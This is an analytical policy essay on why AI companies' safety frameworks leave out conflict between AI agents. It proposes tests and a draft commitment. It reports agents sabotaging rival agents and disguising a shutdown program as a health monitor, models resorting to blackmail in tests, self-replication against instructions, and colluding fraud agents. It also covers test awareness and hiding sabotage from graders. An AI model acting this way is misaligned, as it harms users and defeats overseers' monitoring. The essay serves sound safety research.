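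This problem should shrink as models become better strategists. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models already matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, though they adapted less well than people when an opponent changed strategy. Tests can also be carefully designed to separate unwillingness from incompetence, as Yadav and colleagues did by automating half of the exchange.

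### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, threatens cooperation tests because the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Tilli thinks the danger is greatest when a simulation looks very different from the settings where companies use agents, and a bare table of payoffs is one such simulation.

Cobben and colleagues checked for this by having another model read the written reasoning of ten of the models they tested. It flagged 0.34 per cent of the samples as showing awareness of a test, and no model exceeded 2 per cent. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. A model can also recognise the prisoner's dilemma and give the textbook answer without suspecting that anyone is evaluating it. That might partly explain why models defected so often when they saw only payoffs.

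Evaluation awareness also affects dangerous-capability tests, because a model that knows it is being tested might hide what it can do. Testers can partly correct for this by training the model further on the task until it shows its full ability. In a cooperation test, however, such training would change the tendency they are trying to measure.

### Dangerous-capability tests had similar faults

The evidence on dangerous capabilities was little better when developers wrote their first frameworks, and METR admitted that the tests might not be good enough. Early biology tests relied heavily on small trials and on multiple-choice questions, which measure knowledge rather than laboratory skill.

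Results from dangerous-capability tests also generalise poorly. Models helped novices far more on Zhang's computer-based biology problems than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so predicting laboratory results from a computer exercise seems about as uncertain as predicting market behaviour from a game.

Jia, Bostock and Mak's doubts about the laboratory barrier also raise the question of what such trials measure. Under its framework, OpenAI's general approach to such doubts is to treat test scores as indications and weigh them with other evidence. That is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but someone who wanted OpenAI to adopt conflict evaluations could argue for using their scores in the same way.

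Developers therefore included biological risk in their frameworks when the tests for it still had weak validity, and the tests improved afterwards. Inclusion probably encouraged the improvement, since a company that has promised to assess a risk has a reason to pay for something like Amazon's large uplift study. Developers have made no such promise about cooperation, so the current quality of cooperation tests may partly result from their exclusion from the frameworks.

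Concerns about validity may help explain why OpenAI hasn't added conflict lately, because its standards have risen. Since 2025 it has required a tracked risk to be measurable, so a new category must meet a requirement that biology did not face in 2023. But the higher standard doesn't explain why the first frameworks left conflict out, or why Anthropic has kept a threshold for automated AI research that it admits is hard to apply.

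A crude capability test can still be useful. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so a set of multiple-choice questions could help to clear a weak model. A high score would be ambiguous, but the developer could respond with a harder test. Cooperation tests can't be used in sequence like this, because a model that behaves well in an easy game may fight in a harder one, and a model that defects when it sees only payoffs may cooperate when the game is presented as a story.

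### "Cannot" and "did not, here"

If a model fails a capability test despite thorough elicitation, testers have reason to conclude that it cannot do the task. That conclusion applies to all users, including malicious ones, until someone finds a better elicitation method.

A cooperative run shows only that the agents did not fight under those conditions. They may have had every skill they needed to fight. If Ye and colleagues had tested GPT-5.2 only with the paragraph format, they would not have discovered that a bulleted list removed most of the cooperation. More runs in the same format would have made their estimate of cooperation more precise without revealing this problem.

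Testers could make cooperation tests more informative by searching for conditions that make agents fight, just as they search for prompts that draw out a dangerous skill. If a long and inventive search found none, the result would be nearly as informative as a capability test that the model fails. The search would probably be short with current models, since every model in Anthropic's software dispute retaliated. The developer would then have to estimate how often such conditions arise in real use, which no laboratory test can settle.

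Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. An agent that plants malicious code in a rival's program has shown that it can do so and sometimes will. Testers still have to rule out an odd prompt or a short-sighted calculation as the cause, but they don't need to show that the behaviour is common before warning people about it. Conflict tests are therefore more useful at present for finding problems than for declaring a model safe, and a threshold needs a test that can do both.

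However, developers cannot always insist on proof that a model is incapable. When OpenAI released Astra, it relied partly on tests in which the model never went after forbidden targets, although such tests show only how the model behaved in the tested situations. OpenAI accepted this evidence for a risk that its framework already covered, so the weakness of such evidence alone does not explain why no framework covers conflict.

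## Risk categories that test the explanations

Biological weapons fit every explanation. The threat involves a malicious user, governments asked for tests, companies could set a threshold, the model's contribution is traceable, and experts broadly accept the tests. Because all five conditions hold, this case doesn't help determine which of them mattered. Risks that met only some of the conditions are more informative, because developers included some of these risks in their frameworks and dropped others that met most of the conditions.

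### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI compared its models' arguments with people's and graded the risk from low to critical. In 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked release. Persuasion had therefore reached the highest level of adoption, where a framework sets a threshold with required safeguards.

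In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's risk categories, partly because it fell short of the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, kept investigating influence operations, and supported bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-made content. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews. OpenAI may therefore also have wanted to test less, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

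Google DeepMind made the opposite change five months later. Version 3.0 of its framework, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a form of misuse and set a capability threshold for it. DeepMind said the addition built on its own research into how models manipulate people.

Both companies were considering much the same risk, with the same kinds of malicious user and similar tests, so neither the users nor the tests can explain the difference. The companies may have judged the severity of the risk differently. The EU's code, which made manipulation a specified risk, also appeared in between, and it seems to have led OpenAI to return to the subject in 2026.

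### Automated AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It reasoned that systems able to speed up AI development could produce advances faster than the company could evaluate and address the risks, and that such systems might be an early sign of automation in other sciences. Harm could happen this way without a malicious user, and none of the main official texts of 2023 and 2024 had called for such a test.

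OpenAI at first treated self-improvement as part of model autonomy, but made it a separate tracked category in April 2025, citing the danger of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in AI capabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

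Anthropic's current threshold can also be met in two ways. A model could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, by Anthropic's definition within a factor of five. Or progress in AI could double in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

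To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 it also had to decide whether the threshold would be met if progress stayed steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and it concluded that it would not. These judgments are harder to make than a count of how many of 120 disputes end in sabotage.

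The update that introduced this threshold also downgraded self-replication. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive unaided would have triggered stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, the policy has required only further testing for a model with that ability. Anthropic explained that the original rule had been "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it had in mind did not justify the stronger safeguards. Self-replication had been tested for early on and was included in the White House commitments, but Anthropic still downgraded it after deciding that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

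### Misalignment

Misalignment seems to have entered Anthropic's safety policy partly through the category of automated research. In May 2025 the company wrote that the danger at its lower threshold for AI research generally came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from theft of the model. The rewritten policy of February 2026 added a separate threshold for misaligned AI.

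That threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what they are doing. It sets no score. A developer arguing that such systems will not commit sabotage can point to the systems' propensities, restrictions on what they can access, monitoring, and tests showing that they cannot commit sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic expects the first such arguments to rely heavily on the systems' limited abilities.

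Anthropic therefore accepts evidence about propensity, but only alongside other evidence, and it relies on evidence about capability while it can. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also covers misalignment, but stays closer to a capability test, assessing whether a model reasons well enough, and stealthily enough, to undermine human control if it tried. No one has worked out a comparable set of evidence that would address conflict between agents. The evidence about capability would be weak, because agents that guard networks already have the skills to harm each other.

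*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls loss of control one of the hardest AI risks to analyse concretely, but lawmakers in California and the EU covered it before there was a settled test for it.

### Model welfare

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included an assessment of model welfare, which concerns whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Among other things, Anthropic examined which tasks the model preferred to avoid and what happened when two copies talked freely with each other. Later Claude system cards have included similar assessments.

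The five explanations give almost no reason to expect this assessment. It involves no misuse, governments had shown little interest in it, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model has experiences at all. But in 2024 Anthropic had hired a researcher to work on model welfare, and it could act on the subject without anyone else's cooperation. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly for the models' own sake.

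Model welfare appears in the system cards but in none of the twelve frameworks METR compared, and Anthropic has set no threshold for it. The case is therefore evidence about what gets a test into a system card, which is a much smaller commitment than including it in a framework.

### Shanghai AI Lab's test of collusion

The closest thing to a direct precedent comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese research institute that also trains its own models. METR did not count it among the twelve companies. In July 2025 the lab published a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to models from several developers and assessed seven risks, including collusion.

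The researchers simulated a social network on which agents could post, comment, send private messages and transfer money. Copies of Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, played 100 ordinary users. Ten more agents ran on the model being tested and were told to defraud the others. These ten could see what their accomplices were doing, message them privately and decide whether to work together. The scams came from 28 scenarios based on an existing classification of fraud.

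The table gives the results for six of the models. A private conversation counts as successful if it ended in fraud.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Users defrauded | Successful private conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 17% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 0% |

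DeepSeek-R1's agents divided up the work. A leader told accomplices to pose as relatives or officials to make a post more believable, and the accomplices suggested tactics of their own. When the researchers prevented the fraudsters from cooperating, the share of users defrauded fell from 41 to 17 per cent. This comparison is the best part of the study because it separates the effect of collusion from each agent's own skill at fraud, which many multi-agent tests fail to do. But the lab gave no margin of error, and the results for the 100 users are not independent, because they share a network and one convincing post can fool many of them.

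The lab calculated each model's safety score as 1 minus the share of users defrauded. The weaker Llama and Qwen models scored around 0.95 or higher, mostly because they were bad at fraud. They opened private conversations but hardly ever got money out of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to take part when the harm was obvious, yet scored only 0.83. Tilli had raised the same difficulty about cooperation tests.

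The share of users cheated also depended on how long the simulation ran. In a separate run with DeepSeek-V3, the fraudsters had cheated 13 per cent of users after 50 steps and 18 per cent after 100. With ten times as many agents on both sides, the figures were 7.4 and 16.5 per cent. Both results were below 15 per cent at 50 steps and above it at 100, so anyone setting a limit at that level would have had to specify the number of steps.

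The lab had planned to place each risk in a green, yellow or red zone, with red meaning that work on the model should stop, but it set no limit for collusion and entered "N/A" instead. It explained that collusion is a systemic risk, produced by people, society and technology together, and that thresholds based on a model's capabilities could not fully capture it. This is a rare case of a developer saying publicly why it would not set a threshold for a risk from interacting agents.

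The lab's treatment of self-replication makes that explanation less convincing. The lab proposed an early-warning line for self-replication at a safety score of 0.4, although this behaviour also depended heavily on circumstances. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 90 per cent of trials under ordinary instructions, and in 20 per cent when told not to use the cluster's resources. So the lab would accept an unstable measure when it thought the danger lay in the model, but not when it thought the danger lay partly in society. Shevlane and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2023 when they left structural risks out of their proposal.

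The study also differs from the conflict tests described earlier because the researchers gave the fraudsters a shared goal. This makes it close to an ordinary misuse test in which the criminal has ten assistants. It provides little evidence about whether agents would collude without being told to cheat anyone, and none about how they would settle a dispute.

Later editions have not built on it. In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept collusion in their table of risks but updated only five of the seven areas. They ran no new test for collusion, but they also ran none for biological and chemical risks, so omitting collusion is not much evidence that the lab had lost interest in it. They did study interacting agents, under the heading of uncontrolled AI research. They let agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and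 rewrite their own instructions in response. Attacks on the agents then succeeded somewhat less often, apparently because many of the posts were about security. In mid-2026 version 1.5 was still the newest risk evaluation on the website of AI45Lab, the lab's safety group.

A second version of the framework has since appeared. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document by Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, reports that this version sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Collusion is not among them, which is consistent with the lab's refusal in 2025 to set a threshold.

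The companion document covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and leaves out systemic risks. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes these risks worse, and that they will add them if such evidence appears. The fraud study alone does not settle the matter. DeepSeek-R1, the model most successful at fraud, is open-weight, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came second, is not, and most of the open models did badly.

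### The categories side by side

The table rates each category as it stood when the developer adopted it. "Partly" ranges from tests with known faults to thresholds the developer finds hard to apply. A bold "No" means the developer adopted the category even though that condition was missing.

| Category | Misuse route | Government demand | Workable threshold | Clear attribution | Accepted test | Outcome |
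|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication, Anthropic, 2023 | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Threshold, downgraded in 2024 |
| Persuasion, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Threshold, dropped in 2025 |
| Automated AI research, Anthropic, 2024 | **No** | **No** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Threshold |
| Manipulation, Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Threshold |
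| Misalignment, Anthropic, 2026 | **No** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Threshold |
| Model welfare, Anthropic, 2025 | **No** | **No** | **No** | Yes | **No** | System cards only |
| Collusion, Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Yes | Unclear | **No** | **No** | **No** | Category without a threshold |
| Conflict between agents | No | Partly | No | Only within one company | No | Published research |

A risk category clearly doesn't need a misuse route to receive a threshold, since three categories without one did. Government demand also looks unnecessary, but automated research is the only category with a threshold that supports this. The threshold can be awkward and the test crude, as long as the developer has some version of each to use. Attribution is harder to dismiss as a requirement, because collusion, the one category that plainly lacked it, never got a threshold, though the Shanghai researchers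 gave a different reason for that.

Meeting most of the five conditions doesn't guarantee a risk category a lasting place either. Self-replication met more of them than automated research did, but Anthropic still downgraded it. Anthropic said the harm was not serious enough, as OpenAI did for persuasion, and severity is not one of the conditions. Automated research may have kept its place without a malicious user or a government request because the possible harm was enormous and one company could cause it alone.

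Conflict between AI agents involves no malicious user, government demand for testing it is weak, and it has no threshold or accepted test. When the agents belong to several companies, the harm is also hard to attribute to any one of them. Every risk category that received a threshold was stronger on at least two of these points. Compared with automated research, conflict most lacks an account of how a single developer could cause very severe harm.

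Seven episodes are very few to compare on five conditions. Four of them come from Anthropic, and the ratings are judgements that another reader could reasonably make differently. The developers also copy each other. OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, so two companies that adopt the same category may not have decided independently. The categories were chosen for their unusual histories, so they are useful as counterexamples but a poor basis for estimating how often any condition matters.

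### Advocates and remedies inside the company

Another possibility is that developers adopt a risk when people inside the company argue for it and the company can address it alone. Model welfare fits this explanation because Anthropic had a researcher on the subject and could change how its own models respond to abuse. Automated research also fits because the companies can act on it themselves. OpenAI's required response at the High threshold is better security for its own models, and Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all its important AI development work. The explanation is also consistent with OpenAI dropping persuasion on the grounds that many of the solutions lay with society.

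The collusion study partly fits the explanations. Qibing Ren, one of its main contributors, had also helped create the simulator the researchers built on, so the lab had a specialist and a ready-made test. But the lab had no remedy of its own, and the researchers tested no safeguard against the fraud rings. The operator of a real social network would have been better placed to stop the rings.

Self-replication counts against this explanation. Anthropic weakened its rule even though it could have applied stronger security by itself and the evaluators who had designed the first tests were close to the company. DeepMind's threshold for manipulation also fits poorly, because DeepMind can do no more than OpenAI about society's part in the problem.

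The role of advocacy is also hard to test in hindsight. Somebody must have written every existing category, so each will appear to have had an advocate. A fair test would need records of employees' rejected proposals, which companies don't publish. Anthropic's experiments show that it has people who study conflict between agents, but not whether any of them proposed adding it to the Responsible Scaling Policy. When all the agents are copies of Claude, the company could also apply some remedies by itself, such as monitoring them for sabotage or training them to ask a human to decide. If inside expertise and a remedy were enough to create a category, conflict between copies of Claude should already have one.

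## What advocates of conflict evaluations could learn

Advocates who want safety frameworks to cover conflict should probably start by supplying the missing explanation of how one developer's model could contribute to very severe harm. Some easier steps could also help.

### Describing a specific harm

A useful threat model would predict a measurable harm by a specific date. For example, it might predict that by the end of 2028, security agents working for different companies will cut each other off from a shared payment system and cause more than $1 billion of damage before staff can intervene. California's law uses the same figure. To support the prediction, the advocate would have to pick a real system, find out how many companies let agents block accounts on it, and ask its operators how long repairs would take. This could take months and require people who understand both payment networks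 and game theory.

Advocates may not need conclusive evidence of risk to justify protections. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal account of the company's new policy, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months and one expensive trial later. Advocates can fairly ask developers to treat conflict the same way.

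But Anthropic was dealing with weapons that are known to kill, whereas a forecast of a $1 billion outage would be largely guesswork. Choosing the figure to fit a statute would also make people suspicious of the advocate, and if no such outage happened by the end of 2028, sceptics would quote the forecast for years.

Real cases would be more persuasive. Anthropic has collected examples of agents altering records and hiding code changes, to provide "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". The three incidents that Anderson discusses could do the same for collusion, but agents didn't fight each other in any of them. Anthropic based its scenario of a dispute between three coding agents on behaviour it had seen in real use, but didn't describe the original case. Advocates could ask Anthropic to describe it, which would take them almost no effort.

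### Testing the parts of a conflict

Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring agents' properties one at a time instead of staging whole conflicts. Tilli's list of properties, which came out of a 2025 workshop with people from universities and industry, has five groups.

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Whose interests the agent serves, altruism, spite or a wish to be ahead of others, impartiality between partners, patience |
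| Understanding itself and others | Predicting what others will do, judging whom to trust, knowing its own abilities and preferences, assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitment | Sharing or protecting private information, making credible statements, keeping commitments, persuasion, coercion, deception |
| Norms | Expecting its reputation to matter, understanding norms, following them, punishing those who break them, proposing new institutions |
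| Strategy | Pursuing goals, consistency, rational choice, working out stable outcomes, looking for deals that benefit everyone, choosing allies, resisting exploitation |

Tilli doesn't claim that any of these is good or bad in itself. Resistance to exploitation sounds desirable, for example, but one way to resist is to retaliate.

Under the proposal, researchers would first find out how a property affects what happens when agents interact, and then measure how much of that property a particular model has. Piatti and colleagues took the first step in GovSim, where one kind of prompt helped models preserve a shared resource.

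An experiment by Anthropic shows how the second step could work for judging whom to trust. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent.

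Anthropic didn't test whether agents that are better at spotting lies get into fewer fights, and a more suspicious agent might start more of them. Testers might do better to start with what agents assume about strangers, since the agents in the coding dispute quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They could place an agent in a hundred different settings where it discovers that something has stopped its program, and count how often it retaliates before finding out why. Each run needs only one agent, so the test would take little compute to repeat.

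Tilli acknowledges that if the list omits or misdefines an important property, earlier results may become obsolete. An agent may also show a property with some partners but not with others. Tilli would therefore still use full simulations to check whether agents with given properties behave as predicted. A developer might object, more basically, that a score for assumptions about strangers is only distantly connected to any severe harm.

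### Testing for clear mistakes

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Jesse Clifton wrote the 2020 research agenda on conflict, has a narrower plan. Its April 2026 agenda concerns binding commitments, which Hammond and colleagues, including Clifton, also discuss as a risk factor. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource, and neither can see the other's commitment until later. Both may commit, and then neither successor can back down, even though their demands total 120 per cent.

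The centre's preferred remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the agents could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a fight and accept the result instead of fighting. Suppose they are bargaining over a resource worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a real fight does 30 worth of damage to each side. Each side would then get an average of 50 − 30 = 20 from a real fight and 50 from a simulated one, so both gain without lowering their demands.

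However, the agreement can make agents more stubborn. An agent facing a demand for 60 would rather concede and keep 40 than fight for an average of 20. But if refusing leads only to a simulated fight worth 50, the agent has no reason to concede. The centre therefore expects agents to accept such an agreement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is still studying how to ensure this.

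In its evaluations, the centre looks for unambiguous mistakes. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or read a definition of a safe Pareto improvement and then misidentify one. The second mistake is close to a failed capability test, so testers can mark it wrong without deciding how peaceful a model should be. Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads this work at the centre, gives a workflow for building such tests in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026).

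The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to share its results with safety teams at AI companies and ask them only for changes that are easy to make, such as adding good explanations of these ideas to training data. It avoids grading bargaining behaviour as a whole, partly because training models to be wary of commitments might also delay commitments that would prevent a conflict. Outside experts at a February workshop also stressed testing for unambiguously bad behaviour, according to the centre's *Summer Update 2026*.

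This is probably the easiest kind of conflict test for a developer to accept. It may also be the least informative about current agents, because their fights over servers have little to do with binding a successor. The centre expects clear mistakes in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. It also has very few people to do the work.

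### Finding a place for the tests

Advocates should begin with agents from a single developer. The company can then run the test without anyone else's permission, and can't blame another company for the result. But copies of one model are unusually alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a computer game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for a branch of the code. Disputes among copies may therefore be a poor guide to disputes among agents built on different models.

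Tests of how different companies' models interact would need an organiser. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggested in 2021 that outsiders could help developers reach agreements with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, now seems the obvious organiser. Its issue briefs from 2025 and 2026, listed in its *Publications*, cover biology, cyber risks, thresholds and the security of agents, but none of their titles mentions conflict between agents.

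A test also needs a place in a company's procedures, and adding it to an existing category would be easier than creating a new one. Misalignment is a good candidate. OpenAI already tests alignment when its own staff begin using a model, and Anthropic's reports cover the risk of sabotage. As far as anyone can tell, the agents in Anthropic's coding dispute had no lasting hidden goal and turned to sabotage because of their immediate task. Anderson argues that a safety case is inadequate if it relies on models having no consistent goals across situations, because many copies could go wrong in the same situation at once. A conflict test would provide evidence about that risk.

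But a conflict test in a misalignment category would probably count only sabotage. It would not cover two agents that failed to reach a deal and left both their owners worse off. The test would also depend on the category surviving. Williams and Freund point out that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the references to cyber operations without explaining why. A conflict test under cyber operations would have lost its place too.

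Advocates could also use the EU's code, which names conflict between AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. They could ask the EU's AI Office whether companies have considered conflict and what reasons they gave for leaving it out. They could also give the office a worked example, such as the payment outage, to compare with the companies' answers. This would require legal as well as technical expertise. A company could still decide that the example isn't a systemic risk and explain its decision in a document that the public never sees.

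### Handing over a finished test

A safety team at an AI company is more likely to run a test that already works. Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model can reason about its own situation are a good example to follow. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* packages 11 of these tests so that anyone can install them with one command and run them on a model of their choice. A conflict test packaged the same way would include the simulated servers, the instructions for the agents, and software to detect sabotage.

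Detection would be the hardest part to build. In its lessons from a joint exercise by several governments, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advises testers to assess everything an agent does as well as the outcome, and to define types of failure that don't overlap. Anthropic's count of truces included episodes with lockouts, which shows why this advice matters.

Someone also has to run the test on unreleased models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously. OpenAI has begun to change this. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Persuading one of these groups to include a conflict test may be easier than persuading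 OpenAI to amend its framework.

The scenarios in a cheap public test will end up in training data, and a company can then report a good score with little effort. Advocates would have to keep some scenarios secret and regularly replace the rest for as long as the test was in use.

### A draft commitment

The following if-then commitment is only an illustration. It adapts Anthropic's coding dispute so that the agents work for different customers.

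| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Setting | Three copies of the model work for different customers on a shared server. Each has administrator rights and a task that conflicts with the others' tasks. The instructions don't mention other agents. |
| Number of runs | 1,000, made up of 50 runs in each of 20 versions with different tasks and wording |
| Failure | At any point, an agent disables or damages another customer's agent, account or work without permission, even if it later repairs the damage |
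| Level | Five or more failed runs |
| Required safeguard | The developer doesn't offer the model with administrator rights on shared systems until it adds a monitor that blocks such actions and calls a person. In a repeat of the test with the monitor on, no more than four runs may fail. |

If each of the 1,000 runs independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, four or fewer would fail only about 2.9 per cent of the time, and five or fewer about 6.6 per cent of the time. Four is therefore the most failures a developer can see and still be at least 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate in this test is below 1 per cent.

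If each run lasted four hours, as in Anthropic's experiment, the test would take 12,000 agent-hours. A developer that ran 100 disputes at a time could finish in 40 hours. A large company can afford this, although it would have to repeat the test for every important model.

Because current models would almost certainly fail, the draft proposes something more modest than a pause in development. This follows Karnofsky's view that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. For instance, Anthropic's promise to make its models resist attempts to extract weapons advice led many departments to cooperate on a difficult task they might otherwise have neglected.

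The weakest part of the draft is where it sets the threshold. Nothing about the harm implies that 1 per cent is acceptable and 2 per cent is not. The condition also adds little if every model fails it, since the developer might as well install the monitor straight away. The test would then mostly be useful for checking that the monitor works.

### How a developer could pass without being safer

The overall failure rate can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose a model never attacks another agent in 19 of the 20 versions but does so 8 per cent of the time in the twentieth. On average, it would fail 4 of its 1,000 runs, and it would pass the evaluation about 63 per cent of the time. If most customers use the model in ways that resemble the twentieth version, a pass would be very weak evidence of safety. A separate limit for each version would help, but it would be imprecise with only 50 runs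 of each.

A developer could also train its model to give up whenever it meets another agent. The model would pass the test every time, but customers would lose their work to any more persistent agent. To discourage this, the test could record whether each agent asked a person to decide and whether it protected its own customer's work in the meantime.

Training the model on the test might teach it to hide sabotage. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote a program that repeatedly shut down its rivals' programs, and planned to disguise it as a system health monitor. Anderson warns that using an AI grader to punish bad behaviour during training won't solve the problem if that behaviour still earns high rewards, because the model can keep earning them by misbehaving more subtly. The measured failure rate might then fall only because the detection software was missing more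 of the sabotage.

Some harmful conduct wouldn't count as a failure. The Rust agent that tried to skew Anthropic's speed contest in its favour damaged nothing and had the other agents' consent, though their users might have objected. If testers counted such manoeuvres as failures, they would have to judge when hard bargaining becomes unfair.

An outside assessor could prevent the crudest kinds of gaming by choosing the 20 versions and keeping them secret. The draft still wouldn't test how the model behaves with agents from other developers.

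### Why copying the frameworks might be a mistake

Safety frameworks cover catastrophes, but most conflicts between agents will probably be small. An advocate who gets conflict into a framework by describing a $1 billion outage may get a test that covers only outages that large. Agents could keep deleting each other's work in thousands of offices, and the framework would not require the developer to measure it. If small conflicts turn out to be the main problem, advocates will have spent years on the wrong threat model.

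Conflict is only one of several ways agents can go wrong together. Anderson wants agents that stick to their own tasks when other agents try to lead them astray, but not so stubbornly that they take extreme action. Anderson also wants them to cooperate without colluding, and to be hard to exploit without starting unnecessary fights. A threshold for conflict alone would push developers to fix one of these problems, perhaps by making the others worse. Claude's cartels in Vending-Bench Arena seem to have come from an attempt to fix a different problem, since Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents.

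Another Anthropic experiment shows how hard this balance can be to strike. The researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in these groups gave too little weight to a colleague with new information, whereas those in the scouts experiment trusted a liar too much. Anthropic concluded that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one failure and worsen the other.

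Bargaining skill raises a similar difficulty. An agent that understands what its opponent fears can propose a better compromise or make a more effective threat. Training a model to settle disputes quickly might therefore also make it better at extracting concessions. Tilli's list at least lets researchers measure coercion separately from the search for mutually beneficial deals, which a count of settled disputes does not.

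The frameworks are also becoming less binding. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that they "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning commitments in its February revision. Advocates could spend years getting a framework to cover conflict, and the company could then rewrite it.

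Strict thresholds also put pressure on a company's staff to conclude that a model hasn't crossed them. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. A conflict threshold would be especially vulnerable to it, because staff could always argue about whether a particular act of sabotage was justified.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations depend entirely on regulations that require action after a worrying result, that no such regulations exist, and that people should campaign for them instead. On this view, advocates of conflict tests would be copying a strategy that has already failed. In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, however, regulators find it much easier to require something that companies already do. A voluntary conflict test might therefore be the first step towards a legal requirement,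 though it might also set a low standard that the law then copies.

### Routes outside the thresholds

Conflict may fit better in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap than in a threshold. The roadmap, which Anthropic's new policy created, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Williams and Freund note that the goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. One goal could be to build, by a certain date, a monitor that stops most sabotage between Claude agents. Anthropic could adopt this goal without deciding that conflict is catastrophic, but it could also drop the goal later and face only embarrassment.

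Advocates would find it even easier to get a result into a system card, and publishing a result can have an effect by itself. Anthropic's researchers published scenarios in which models resorted to blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing that behaviour in the same tests. This is encouraging for advocates, although improvement on a published test doesn't show that models behave better elsewhere.

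Relying on system cards would mostly reach the companies that already disclose the most. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer, a researcher behind an index of AI agents, as saying that most developers share little information about safety or evaluations. Customers may most need to know about agents from the less open developers.

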